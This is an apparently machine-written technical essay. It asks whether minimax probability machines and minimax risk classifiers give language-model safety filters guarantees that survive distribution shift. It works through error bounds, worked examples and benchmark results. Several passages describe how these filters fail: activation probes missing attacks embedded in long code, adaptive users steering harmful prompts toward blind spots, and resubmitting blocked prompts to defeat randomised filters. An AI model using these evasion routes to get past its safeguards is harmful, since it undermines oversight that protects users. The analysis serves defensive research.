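# Do moment-based minimax classifiers protect AI safety filters against distribution shift?

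## Safety filters, moments and what a worst-case guarantee promises

A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a prompt to a language model, or the model's output, is harmful, so that the system can block it or escalate it for review. Developers train these filters on past examples and then run them on new data, which always differs somewhat from the training data. This difference is called distribution shift. One way to prepare for it is minimax training, which chooses the classifier that minimises the maximum error rate across all data distributions that share certain averages, called moments, with the training examples.

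Two families of classifier work this way. The minimax probability machine, from *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002), needs only the mean and covariance of each class. Minimax risk classifiers instead use the averages of many chosen features. Nobody seems to have published a test of either as a safety filter for a language model, so any verdict on them has to combine theorems about these classifiers with measurements of other filters.

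### Where a filter sits and how it fails

Jailbreaks are prompts that users craft to get past a model's safeguards. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts filters by whether they act before the model receives the prompt, while it is computing, or after it has answered. A filter that acts during the computation can read activations, the internal numerical vectors a language model computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

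*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest is a linear probe, which takes the activation vector at each token (a word or part of a word) and computes a weighted sum of its coordinates, using fixed weights. It then averages these sums over the whole prompt to get a single score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can intervene.

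Deployed systems stack several filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that sorts conversations by topic and sends anything that touches on dangerous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model, which blocks responses above a certain level of risk. For the two larger models in the family, activation classifiers also run during generation. When one of them fires, the system pauses output to the user while a second check confirms the harm or clears the answer. The safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) build on the same stack.

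A filter's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of benign items it flags. OpenAI reports that its whole system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in test sets that OpenAI built to be hard, so the false negative rates were 5.2% and 19.4%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and where to set it is partly a policy decision. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in this field could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of diverted biology requests fell by about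 85%.

Even a low false positive rate matters because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is usually tiny. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would contain output that broke its harassment policy. If 10 of every 100,000 items are harmful, a filter with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 9 of the 10 harmful items. It would also flag about 1,000 benign ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

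This is why Kramár and colleagues weighted errors on ordinary benign traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds. More false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that uses little compute and only escalates traffic to a later stage, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. But the full system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged just 0.05% of production traffic in testing. A guarantee about a filter's errors has to be useful at rates that low.

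### Means, covariances and feature averages

Suppose a filter scores each prompt and flags any that score above 3. If five harmful prompts score 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the filter flags them all.

The mean score is 7. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4, and the standard deviation is its square root, 2. Covariance needs a second measurement, such as length. Suppose the same five prompts are 4, 5, 3, 2 and 1 hundred words long, with a mean of 3. The covariance is the average product of each score's difference from 7 and the matching length's difference from 3, which is (−3 − 2 + 0 − 1 − 6)/5 = −2.4. The negative sign means longer harmful prompts tend to get lower scores. With many measurements per prompt, as with the coordinates of an activation vector, the means form a vector, and the variances and covariances form a square table called the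 covariance matrix.

A feature average is more general because it can be the average of any function of the prompt. The function could be 1 for prompts longer than 250 words and 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 0.6 here. It could also be the square of the score, which averages 53. Subtracting the squared mean, 49, gives the variance, 4. So means and covariances can be computed from the averages of one particular set of features.

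These numbers leave out nearly everything about the shape of the data. Every row below has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.

| How the harmful prompts score | Share the filter misses |
|---|---|
| One fifth each at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 | 0% |
| Half at 5, half at 9 | 0% |
| A bell curve (normal distribution) | 2.3% |
| One eighth at 3, three quarters at 7, one eighth at 11 | 12.5% |
| One fifth at 3, four fifths at 8 | 20% |

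On a graph, the second and fourth rows would look very different. One has two equal clumps with nothing between them. The other has a tall spike at the mean and two small outliers, one of which the filter misses completely.

The fourth row follows a construction for Chebyshev's inequality from *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024). Under the inequality, at most 1/k² of any distribution can lie k or more standard deviations from its mean. The threshold of 3 is two standard deviations below the mean of 7, so at most a quarter of the prompts can be that far from the mean, and in the fourth row exactly a quarter are. But half of those are at 11, where the filter works. The last row puts all its outliers on the low side and reaches 20%, the largest share of prompts at 3 or below that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have.

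### Two kinds of promise

Ordinary training picks the classifier that does best on average over the training examples. The developer then tests it on examples held back from training. If it misses 100 of 10,000 held-back harmful prompts, its false negative rate is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but it does need future prompts to come from the same source as the 10,000. If they come from somewhere else, the false negative rate on them could be anything.

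Minimax training starts from a collection of distributions, the uncertainty set (the optimisation literature often says "ambiguity set"). For each candidate classifier, find the distribution in the set that gives it the highest error rate. Then choose the classifier for which that highest rate is lowest:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \Pr_{P}(h \text{ is wrong})$$

Here h is the classifier and 𝒰 is the uncertainty set. The resulting value is the worst-case bound, the largest error rate that any distribution in the set can produce. For a moment-based method, the set contains every distribution with the stated moments. In the toy example the classifier is already fixed, so the bound is just the inner maximum, which is 20%. The error rate is therefore at most 20% for all five rows and for every other distribution with the same mean and variance, including ones no developer has seen.

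Kuhn and colleagues point out that moment sets always include some implausible distributions, which a developer with plenty of data could safely rule out. An example here is traffic in which every prompt scores exactly 3 or exactly 8. The bound has to cover these distributions too, so it will usually be well above the error rate on real traffic.

If the set contains only one distribution, minimax training is the same as ordinary training. When the set contains every possible distribution, the bound on false negatives is 100% for any filter that misses even one possible harmful prompt, because one of those distributions consists only of that prompt. Fixing the moments gives a set between these two extremes.

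Developers have to estimate the moments from a sample, so the estimates carry some error. The usual remedy is to let the moments vary within a range. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result by Delage and Ye, who showed how to widen the range around a sample's mean and covariance until the resulting set contains, with whatever confidence one wants, the distribution that produced the sample. But if next month's traffic has different moments, the result covers it only if those moments also fall inside the range. A range sized for sampling error may be much too narrow to include them.

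### How traffic changes

The wording or length of prompts can change while the underlying requests stay much the same. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts only, then tested them on attacks placed before, after or within large amounts of computer code. The linear probe missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. The probe averages activations across the prompt, which largely explains the difference. When the harmful request is a small part of the prompt, the average activation comes almost entirely from the surrounding code. In terms of moments, the mean of the harmful class has moved towards that of the benign class.

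The base rate can also change, for example when a news story sends a wave of curious or malicious users to a chatbot. This is the easy case for a guarantee that bounds each class's error separately, as the minimax probability machine's does, because the moments of each class stay the same. If the filter errs on at most 20% of harmful items and at most 20% of benign ones, it errs on at most 20% of any mixture of the two. However, the share of alarms that are correct does change. In the earlier example, with 10 harmful items in 100,000, about one alarm in 112 was correct. If the base rate falls to 1 in 100,000, about one in 1,100 is correct, even though neither error rate has changed.

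Developers also replace the model underneath the filter every few months. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Means and covariances from the old model's activations are therefore no guide to the new one's. A filter that classifies only the text of prompts avoids this problem, but one that classifies outputs may not, since a new model writes differently.

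All of these changes are ordinary drift, meaning that none of them is a response to the filter. In adaptive shift, users learn what the filter blocks and adjust. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, makes much the same distinction. It measures how well detectors carry over from one fixed dataset to another, treats attacks by determined adversaries as a separate problem, and recommends checking for both before deployment.

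The worst-case bound holds whenever the new moments lie in the set, whatever caused the traffic to change, even if the cause is an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works. Once the moments fall outside the set, the bound no longer applies, even if the change was innocent. The cause still helps in judging how likely the moments are to stay inside the set. Someone trying to get past the filter has a strong incentive to move harmful prompts towards its blind spots, whereas there is no particular reason to expect ordinary drift to do this.

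Moment-based training can therefore protect a safety filter only if the bound is small enough to be useful and deployed traffic stays in the uncertainty set. A 20% ceiling on false positives would allow a filter to flag one benign request in five, while Anthropic's production system flags about one request in 2,000. Traffic would also have to stay in the set month after month, even as prompts get longer, new models appear and users try to push it out.

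## How the minimax probability machine turns means and covariances into an error bound

In the earlier toy example, the boundary lay two standard deviations from the harmful mean, so the filter could miss at most 1/(1 + 2²), or 20%, of harmful prompts. The minimax probability machine (MPM) is based on this formula. A real filter combines many measurements into a score, and training an MPM means choosing the weights and threshold that make the error bound as small as possible for both classes at once.

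Take a filter with two measurements per prompt, z₁ and z₂, which could be two coordinates of an activation vector. Benign prompts average (0, 0) and harmful prompts average (4, 4). In both classes z₁ has variance 1, z₂ has variance 4 and their covariance is zero, so each class has the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The developer knows nothing else about either class. The MPM for this problem flags a prompt when 4z₁ + z₂ is at least 10, and it guarantees that each class's error rate is at most 16.7%.

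### From a mean and a variance to a bound

We take the rule as given for now and start with its guarantee, which limits how many harmful prompts the filter can miss. Each prompt's score is s = 4z₁ + z₂. Harmful prompts have a mean score of 4·4 + 4 = 20, and the variance of their scores is 4²·1 + 1²·4 = 20. The filter misses the harmful prompts that score below 10.

The quantity (22 − s)²/144 is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever s is 10 or less, because 12² = 144. Its average over all harmful prompts is therefore at least the share of them that score 10 or less. This average depends only on the mean and variance of the scores, because the average squared distance from 22 is the variance plus the squared distance from 22 to the mean, which is 20 + 2² = 24. So at most 24/144, or one sixth, of harmful prompts score 10 or less.

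Any number above 20 would have given a valid bound in place of 22, but 22 gives the lowest one. The general version uses the separation κ, which is the distance from a class mean to the boundary in standard deviations of that class's scores. The best number to use is the one that lies 1/κ standard deviations beyond the mean, on the side away from the boundary. The same calculation then gives

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le \frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}$$

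This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. In the example κ = 10/√20 = √5, or about 2.24, and the bound is 1/(1 + 5).

*Minimax Probability Machine*, the 2001 conference paper by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues that introduced the method, starts from a many-dimensional version of this result. This version uses the shortest distance from the class mean to the region where the classifier errs, again measured in standard deviations. When the boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, that distance is κ and the two versions agree.

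### Choosing the weights and the threshold

The weights can now vary. Let a be the list of weights and b the threshold. The filter flags a prompt when its score aᵀz, the weighted sum of its measurements, is at least b. Let μ_H and μ_B be the mean vectors of the harmful and benign classes, and Σ_H and Σ_B their covariance matrices. The scores of harmful prompts have mean aᵀμ_H and standard deviation √(aᵀΣ_H a), and those of benign prompts have mean aᵀμ_B and standard deviation √(aᵀΣ_B a).

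To hold both error rates to 1/(1 + κ²), the threshold has to be at least κ standard deviations below the harmful mean and at least κ standard deviations above the benign mean:

$$a^\top\mu_H - b \ \ge\ \kappa\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_H a}, \qquad b - a^\top\mu_B \ \ge\ \kappa\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_B a}$$

A threshold that satisfies both exists whenever the gap between the two mean scores has room for both distances. Adding the two inequalities makes b drop out:

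$$\kappa \ \le\ \frac{a^\top(\mu_H-\mu_B)}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_H a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_B a}}$$

So for any choice of weights, the best possible κ is the gap between the mean scores divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Doubling all the weights doubles the top and the bottom and changes nothing. One can therefore fix the gap at 1 and make the sum of standard deviations as small as possible:

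$$\min_a\ \sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_H a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_B a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top(\mu_H-\mu_B)=1$$

The separation κ is 1 divided by this minimum. At the optimum, only one threshold satisfies both constraints, and it lies the same number of standard deviations from each mean.

The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Lanckriet and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to solve it grows roughly as the cube of the number of measurements. Estimating the moments adds to this, and the total is comparable to the computation needed to train a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that puts its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples.

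Here is how some possible scores compare in the example.

| Score | Gap between class means | Standard deviation in each class | κ | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ alone | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| z₁ + z₂ | 8 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 23.8% |
| z₁ alone | 4 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 4z₁ + z₂ | 20 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 16.7% |

The second measurement is noisier than the first, and giving it the same weight as the first is worse than ignoring it. Giving it a quarter of the first's weight helps. The best weights are 0.2 and 0.05 when scaled so that the gap between the class means is 1. Each class then has a standard deviation of about 0.224, the two add up to 0.447, and κ is again 1/0.447 ≈ 2.24.

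Geometrically, the points κ standard deviations from a class mean form an ellipse around it, which grows with κ. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori, 2012) describes the MPM as the search for the smallest κ at which the two classes' ellipses meet. In the example, they touch at (2, 2) when κ reaches √5, and the filter's boundary is the line tangent to both ellipses at that point.

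### A worst case that reaches the bound

The Chebyshev argument also shows that, in the worst traffic, every harmful prompt scores either 10 or 22. The share of harmful prompts at 10 or below can be exactly one sixth only if (22 − s)²/144 equals 1 for every prompt in that share and 0 for every other harmful prompt.

If one sixth of the harmful prompts lie at 10 and five sixths at 22, the mean is (10 + 5·22)/6 = 20. The squared distances from the mean are 100 and 4, so the variance is (100 + 5·4)/6 = 20. Both values are as required. Because most harmful prompts lie only slightly beyond the mean, where the filter catches them easily, the variance allows a minority to lie much further out on the wrong side.

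The filter flags a prompt that scores exactly 10, so the minority must score just below 10 to be missed. At 9.99 it can make up 16.64% of the class, and the miss rate approaches one sixth as the minority's score approaches 10. For benign prompts, the mirror-image distribution, with one sixth at 10 and five sixths at −2, reaches the bound exactly.

This also works in the original two measurements. We can centre one sixth of the harmful prompts on (2, 2), where the ellipses touch, and the rest on (4.4, 4.4), then shift half of each group by about (0.45, −1.79) and the other half by the opposite amount. The shifts leave every score unchanged, and the whole class has mean (4, 4) and covariance matrix Σ. Therefore, no one can prove a tighter bound for this rule from means and covariances alone.

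Real prompts will not fall on two parallel lines, but a milder version of this pattern could occur. If one jailbreak technique accounts for a sixth of harmful prompts and makes their activations look half benign, the harmful class has a large group that is easy to classify and a small group near the boundary.

### The same boundary as for bell curves

Suppose the developer instead assumes that both classes are Gaussian, so their scores follow bell curves. A fraction Φ(−κ) of a bell curve lies more than κ standard deviations from the mean on one side, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At κ = 2.24 this is about 1.3%, far below the minimax bound of 16.7%.

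Both assumptions give the same filter, however, because the error limit falls as κ rises under either one. The best rule is therefore the one with the largest κ, and solving the problem above finds it. Lanckriet and colleagues note that with Gaussian classes, the optimisation returns the same boundary and a higher predicted accuracy.

The same reasoning covers assumptions between the two extremes. *Training Effective Node Classifiers for Cascade Classification* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) lists the formulas that link κ to the worst-case error for four families of distribution. With κ² = 5, the formulas give these limits.

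| Assumption about each class | Formula | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/(1 + κ²) | 16.7% |
| Symmetric about the mean | 1/(2κ²) | 10% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2/(9κ²) | 4.4% |
| Gaussian | Φ(−κ) | 1.3% |

All four rows describe the same filter. In the basic method, then, worst-case reasoning changes the certified error bound but not the classifier. A developer who switches from a Gaussian design of this kind to an MPM gets no additional protection when traffic changes, because the new filter blocks exactly what the old one blocked. The developer gains only a more cautious bound on how often the filter can fail.

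The MPM is also close to linear discriminant analysis, a much older classifier. Both fix the gap between mean scores at 1, but linear discriminant analysis minimises the sum of the two variances, while the MPM minimises the sum of the two standard deviations. El Ghaoui (2002) compares the two problems in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*. If the classes have equal covariances, the same weights minimise both sums, and they are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_H − μ_B). In the example, dividing each coordinate's gap by its variance gives the weights 4/1 = 4 and 4/4 = 1.

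When the covariances differ, discriminant analysis and the MPM generally weight the measurements differently, though the effect on the bound can be slight. If the variance of z₁ among harmful prompts were 9 instead of 1, discriminant analysis would weight the two measurements in the ratio 44 to 56, and the MPM would weight them almost equally. With the best threshold for each, the worst-case bound would be 35.0% for discriminant analysis and 34.8% for the MPM. The MPM also has a clear rule for setting its threshold and a clear probabilistic interpretation, both of which discriminant analysis lacks, as El Ghaoui notes.

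Both methods ignore individual training examples once they have computed the averages. Huang, Yang and colleagues propose a stricter classifier in *Maxi-Min Margin Machine*. It requires every training example to lie some number of standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. Adding up these requirements over each class leaves only the requirement on the mean, which gives the MPM. If a safety team trains an MPM on fifty prompts that its filter must never let through, those prompts can only influence the averages, and the filter may well miss some of them.

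### Curved boundaries

A straight boundary fails if, for example, harmful prompts lie on both sides of the benign ones. The standard remedy is to add features computed from the original two measurements, such as z₁², z₂² and z₁z₂. A rule that is linear in the expanded set of features traces a curve in the original measurements.

Long lists of features would make the computation unwieldy. Lanckriet and colleagues avoid this by showing that the best weights are always a combination of the training examples' feature lists. The optimisation then needs only a similarity value, called a kernel, for each pair of training examples. They test the Gaussian kernel, which is near 1 for two examples close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The amount of computation now depends on the number of examples instead of the number of features, so 100,000 training prompts would produce a table of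 ten billion similarity values.

Kernels also change which distributions the guarantee covers. Once z₁² is one of the features, the covariance matrix depends on the average of z₁⁴. If traffic keeps the same means and covariances of z₁ and z₂ but has a different average of z₁⁴, the linear MPM's bound still applies, but the curved version's does not. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinite list of features whose mean determines the entire distribution. With exact moments, the uncertainty set would therefore contain just one distribution for each class, and any change in a class's traffic would fall outside it. Kernel versions tend to give lower error bounds, but one drawback is that those bounds cover fewer kinds of traffic.

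A neural network can learn the features instead. *Deep Minimax Probability Machine* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2019) replaces the last layer of an image classifier with the MPM objective and trains the whole network on it. The paper tests this on two standard image datasets, with ten tasks per dataset, each separating one class from all the others. Accuracy was close to that of the same network with an ordinary last layer, and the average gap on the harder dataset, CIFAR-10, was 0.31 percentage points. The network learns to pull together the same training examples that supply the means and covariances, so the bound is likely to look better on those examples than on new ones. A linear MPM on the activations of an existing language model would have less of this problem, because that model's features were not trained to serve as inputs to the filter.

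### When one kind of error matters more

The basic MPM gives both classes the same error bound, which is rarely suitable for a safety filter because missed attacks and false alarms are seldom equally harmful.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine*, study two variants that don't require both classes to have the same worst-case error bound. In one, the biased MPM, the developer sets a ceiling on the worst-case error of the less important class, and the optimisation minimises the bound for the other. In the example, the class means are 4.47 standard deviations apart along the score. Moving the threshold towards one mean raises that class's error bound and lowers the other's.

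| Threshold on 4z₁ + z₂ | Bound on false positives | Bound on false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 50% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 13.4 | 10% | 31.6% |
| 19.5 | 5% | 98.7% |

Once the threshold reaches the harmful mean at 20, the bound on false negatives is 100% and the bound on false positives is 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%. No linear rule for these two classes can guarantee a lower false-positive rate while keeping the bound on false negatives below 100%. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of limit in heart-disease records, with patients who have the disease as the important class. Their linear version could guarantee at most about 90% accuracy on healthy patients, and at that point it guaranteed nothing for sick patients.

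The biased MPM looks more promising for the first stage of a stacked filter. Shen and colleagues work on object detection, where a program may examine over a million patches of an image to find one face. It passes the patches through a series of small classifiers, any of which can reject a patch for good. A typical goal is for each stage to keep 99.7% of the faces and wrongly pass half of everything else. If the stages err independently, about 94% of the faces remain after 20 stages, with roughly one false alarm per million patches. Filters that all use the same activations probably would not err independently.

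For a stage like this, Shen and colleagues set the ceiling on false positives at 50% and assume that the less important class is symmetric. The best threshold is then the mean of that class, and its covariance matrix is not needed. In the example, the threshold falls to 0, and the filter would miss at most 4.8% of harmful prompts, whatever the shape of the harmful class. The 50% ceiling depends on the symmetry assumption. Without it, nearly all benign prompts could score just above their mean while a handful scored far below, and the filter would flag almost everything. Huang and colleagues construct a distribution like this to explain why the bound on a class is vacuous when the boundary runs through its mean.

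The other variant, the minimum-error MPM, minimises the total worst-case error, with each class weighted by its share of the data. This weighting fails when one class is rare. If 10 prompts in 100,000 are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is wrong on 0.01% of traffic. To match that error rate in the worst case, a working filter would need a decision boundary about 100 standard deviations from the benign mean, so the optimal solution is to flag nothing.

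Huang and colleagues' experiments on the Pima diabetes records, where the smaller class makes up about a third of the data, show a mild form of this. The basic linear MPM guaranteed 32.0% accuracy on each class. The minimum-error version guaranteed 62.9% on the larger class and 0.9% on the smaller one. Overall test accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.8%. A developer could instead choose the weights to reflect how serious each error is. *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (2021) describes a version for imbalanced data that gives the two classes equal weight regardless of their size.

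With unequal weights, worst-case and Gaussian reasoning produce different filters. Suppose a fifth of the prompts in the running example are harmful and the developer minimises total error. The Gaussian threshold is about 11.4. The worst-case threshold is about 13.0, because 1/(1 + κ²) falls much more slowly than a Gaussian tail, so the threshold has to be farther from the larger benign class. If the classes are Gaussian, the worst-case filter misses 5.8% of harmful prompts and the Gaussian filter misses 2.7%. The worst-case filter has fewer false positives, but its total error is higher, at 1.3% against 1.0%.

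### What the benchmarks measured

In their 2001 paper, Lanckriet and colleagues tested the basic MPM on five small datasets. They split each one at random into 90% training and 10% test data, repeated this 50 times and averaged the results. The table gives their figures as error rates.

| Dataset | Bound, linear | Test error, linear | Bound, Gaussian kernel | Test error, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
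| Twonorm (synthetic) | 19.8% | 4.0% | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| Breast cancer | 15.6% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Ionosphere | 36.7% | 14.6% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| Pima diabetes | 68.8% | 26.2% | 67.0% | 25.4% |
| Sonar | 37.6% | 24.9% | 12.9% | 10.2% |

The average test error stayed below the bound in every case. The gap varied widely, and the bound for the diabetes data is worthless because it is no lower than the 50% error rate that tossing a coin would guarantee. The MPMs were about as accurate as SVMs. The linear MPM beat the linear SVM on three of the five datasets, and the kernel MPM beat the kernel SVM on two.

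None of this tests distribution shift, because a random split draws the training and test data from the same source. Their means and covariances differ only by sampling error, so the condition for the guarantee holds almost by construction. Testing shift would require training on one source and testing on another with different means.

Twonorm is a clean test of the theory because both of its classes are Gaussian with equal covariances. When Huang and colleagues repeated the linear experiment on it, they got a bound of 19.9%, which corresponds to a separation of about 2.0. Gaussian classes with that separation have an error rate of 2.2%, and they measured 2.1%. The bound held, but it was about nine times the actual error rate.

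Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2007), in *Minimax Support Vector Machines*, compared classifiers by the larger of their two error rates, which is the quantity the MPM bounds. They used the test data to set the linear MPM's allowances for error in the moments, which gave it an advantage. A linear SVM tuned by cross-validation, meaning repeated trials on held-back parts of the training data, still did better on 8 of 11 datasets. On one set of thyroid records, the SVM's larger error rate was 19.7%, against 38.7% for the MPM. On most of these datasets, then, estimating the larger error rate directly and tuning for it reduced it more than minimising a bound on it.

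Once Davenport and colleagues removed 90% of the training examples from one class, the MPM did better on 6 of the 11 datasets, although where it lost, it tended to lose by more. This half of the experiment is more relevant to safety filters, whose developers usually have far fewer harmful examples than benign ones, and its result is roughly a draw. The settings were still chosen using test data, an advantage a developer would not have.

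The most recent study, *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines* (Maldonado, López and colleagues, 2026), compares worst-case and Gaussian versions of the same methods. A Gaussian version came first among the ten classifiers in 71% of cases. For the minimum-error MPM and two other variants, the Gaussian version beat its worst-case counterpart 90% of the time. The Gaussian versions did best mainly on datasets with 1,000 examples or more.

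That result fits the threshold example above. These variants allow the two classes to have different bounds, so the boundary's position depends partly on the assumed shape of the distributions. A boundary placed for two-point distributions is in the wrong place for data shaped more like a bell curve. A worst-case version might make up the difference on traffic whose shape had changed but whose means and covariances had not, though testing this would need a different experiment.

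Huang and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem to argue that scores tend to resemble a bell curve. Under this theorem, a weighted sum of many independent measurements tends towards a bell curve, provided no small group of them dominates. The coordinates of an activation vector are not independent, so a developer would have to check whether a filter's scores resemble a bell curve in the tail near the threshold, where the errors are and data is scarcest.

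## Minimax risk classifiers, which match averages of many features

An MPM always works from means and covariances. A minimax risk classifier (MRC) lets the developer choose which averages to match, and it bounds the overall error rate across harmful and benign prompts combined. *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) introduced the method. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) added a theorem for distributions outside the uncertainty set, the case that matters most under distribution shift.

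### Features, averages and tolerances

An MRC starts from a feature mapping Φ, a function that turns a prompt x and a label y into a list of numbers. The list usually contains measurements of the prompt, with a separate copy for each label. If the measurement is "longer than 250 words", one entry is 1 for long harmful prompts and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for long benign prompts and 0 otherwise.

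If 2% of the training prompts are harmful and half of those are long, the first entry averages 0.01. This average depends on both how common harmful prompts are and what share of them are long, so it changes with the base rate even if harmful prompts themselves stay the same. The MPM's moments describe each class separately, so a change in the base rate doesn't affect them.

The developer computes the average τ of each entry over the training examples and chooses a tolerance λ for each. The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution of prompts and labels whose averages fall within the tolerances:

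$$\mathcal{U} = \{P : |\mathbb{E}_P[\Phi(x,y)] - \tau| \le \lambda\}$$

The inequality applies to each entry of the list.

Tolerances can come from standard results on sampling error. For a single feature that lies between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.02 at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 labelled prompts. With 1,000 measurements and two labels, there are 2,000 averages to estimate, which requires about 56,000 prompts according to the formula that Mazuelas and colleagues give. The number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of the number of averages, so matching many features is feasible.

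### A filter with one feature

Suppose an existing classifier gives each prompt a score ψ between −1 (clearly benign) and 1 (clearly harmful). Let y be 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones. The only feature is the product yψ, which is positive when the score has the correct sign. It averages 0.8 in training, and the tolerance is 0.02, so the uncertainty set contains all traffic in which yψ averages between 0.78 and 0.82.

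The MRC for this problem is a randomised rule. It gives a prompt the label y with probability (1 + yψ)/2, so it flags a prompt that scores 0.6 with probability 80%. Its chance of error on a prompt whose true label is y is (1 − yψ)/2, and its error rate over all traffic is therefore (1 − average of yψ)/2. The lowest average in the set is 0.78, which gives the worst-case bound:

$$\frac{1-\tau+\lambda}{2} = \frac{1-0.8+0.02}{2} = 11\%$$

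The highest average, 0.82, gives a lower bound of 9%. Training thus produces an interval for the error rate without any test data.

Randomising reduces errors on prompts that score close to zero but on the wrong side. A rule that flags every prompt scoring above zero does worst on traffic where 78% of prompts have perfect scores and the other 22% lie barely on the wrong side of zero. It gets all of the 22% wrong, while the randomised rule gets about half of them right. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that the deterministic version of an MRC, which always picks the more probable label, errs at most twice as often as the randomised one. In this example, the worst case can come arbitrarily close to that factor of two.

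On ordinary traffic, the threshold rule can make fewer errors than the randomised rule. If yψ were exactly 0.8 for every prompt, the threshold rule would never err and the randomised rule would err 10% of the time. The 11% bound is close to the randomised rule's true error partly because that rule makes mistakes the threshold rule would avoid.

Randomising is also a problem in a safety filter, because a user can resubmit a blocked prompt until it gets through. A harmful prompt that scores 0.6 would pass on about one attempt in five, so a developer would probably deploy the deterministic version and accept a bound of 22%.

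### How training chooses the weights

The Chebyshev argument behind the MPM used a quadratic function of the score. This function was never smaller than the error, and its average depended only on known moments. The MRC uses a weighted sum of features for the same purpose. In the example, that function is 1/2 − yψ/2.

In general, let μ be the list of weights and h(y|x) the probability that the rule gives prompt x the label y. The rule has to satisfy

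$$h(y|x) \ \ge\ \Phi(x,y)^\top\mu - \varphi(\mu) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

where φ(μ) is a constant. Since the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1, the lower limits on the right cannot add up to more than 1 for any set of labels C. The smallest constant that makes this possible is

$$\varphi(\mu) = \max_{x,\,C}\ \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu - 1}{|C|}$$

With two labels, C can be "harmful", "benign" or both together.

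The chance of error on a prompt is 1 − h(y|x), which is now at most 1 + φ(μ) − Φ(x,y)ᵀμ. Averaging over traffic replaces Φ with its average. In the worst case, every average is off by its full tolerance in the unhelpful direction, which adds λᵀ|μ|. Training makes the total as small as possible:

$$\min_\mu\ 1 - \tau^\top\mu + \varphi(\mu) + \lambda^\top|\mu|$$

This problem is convex, and its minimum is the worst-case bound. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that no rule, linear or not, has a lower worst-case bound. In the example, the best weight is 1/2 and φ is −1/2, so the minimum is 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.11.

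The last term discourages weight on features whose averages are poorly known, and it often sets weights to exactly zero. Many ordinary classifiers use the same kind of penalty, called L1 regularisation, but developers usually have to tune its strength by trial and error. In an MRC, the tolerances can determine the strength directly.

A second convex problem gives the lower bound. Similar problems bound the error of any fixed rule over the set, so a developer could in principle certify an existing filter this way without retraining it.

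### When the averages leave the set

The limit on the chance of error holds for each prompt separately, so it can be averaged over any distribution, inside the set or not. If deployed traffic has feature averages τ′, the filter's error rate is at most 1 + φ(μ) − τ′ᵀμ. Comparing this with the training bound gives the upper bound in the theorem for distributions outside the set, Theorem 7 in the paper by Mazuelas and colleagues:

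$$\text{error} \ \le\ \text{worst-case bound} + \sum_i \left(|\tau'_i-\tau_i|-\lambda_i\right)|\mu_i|$$

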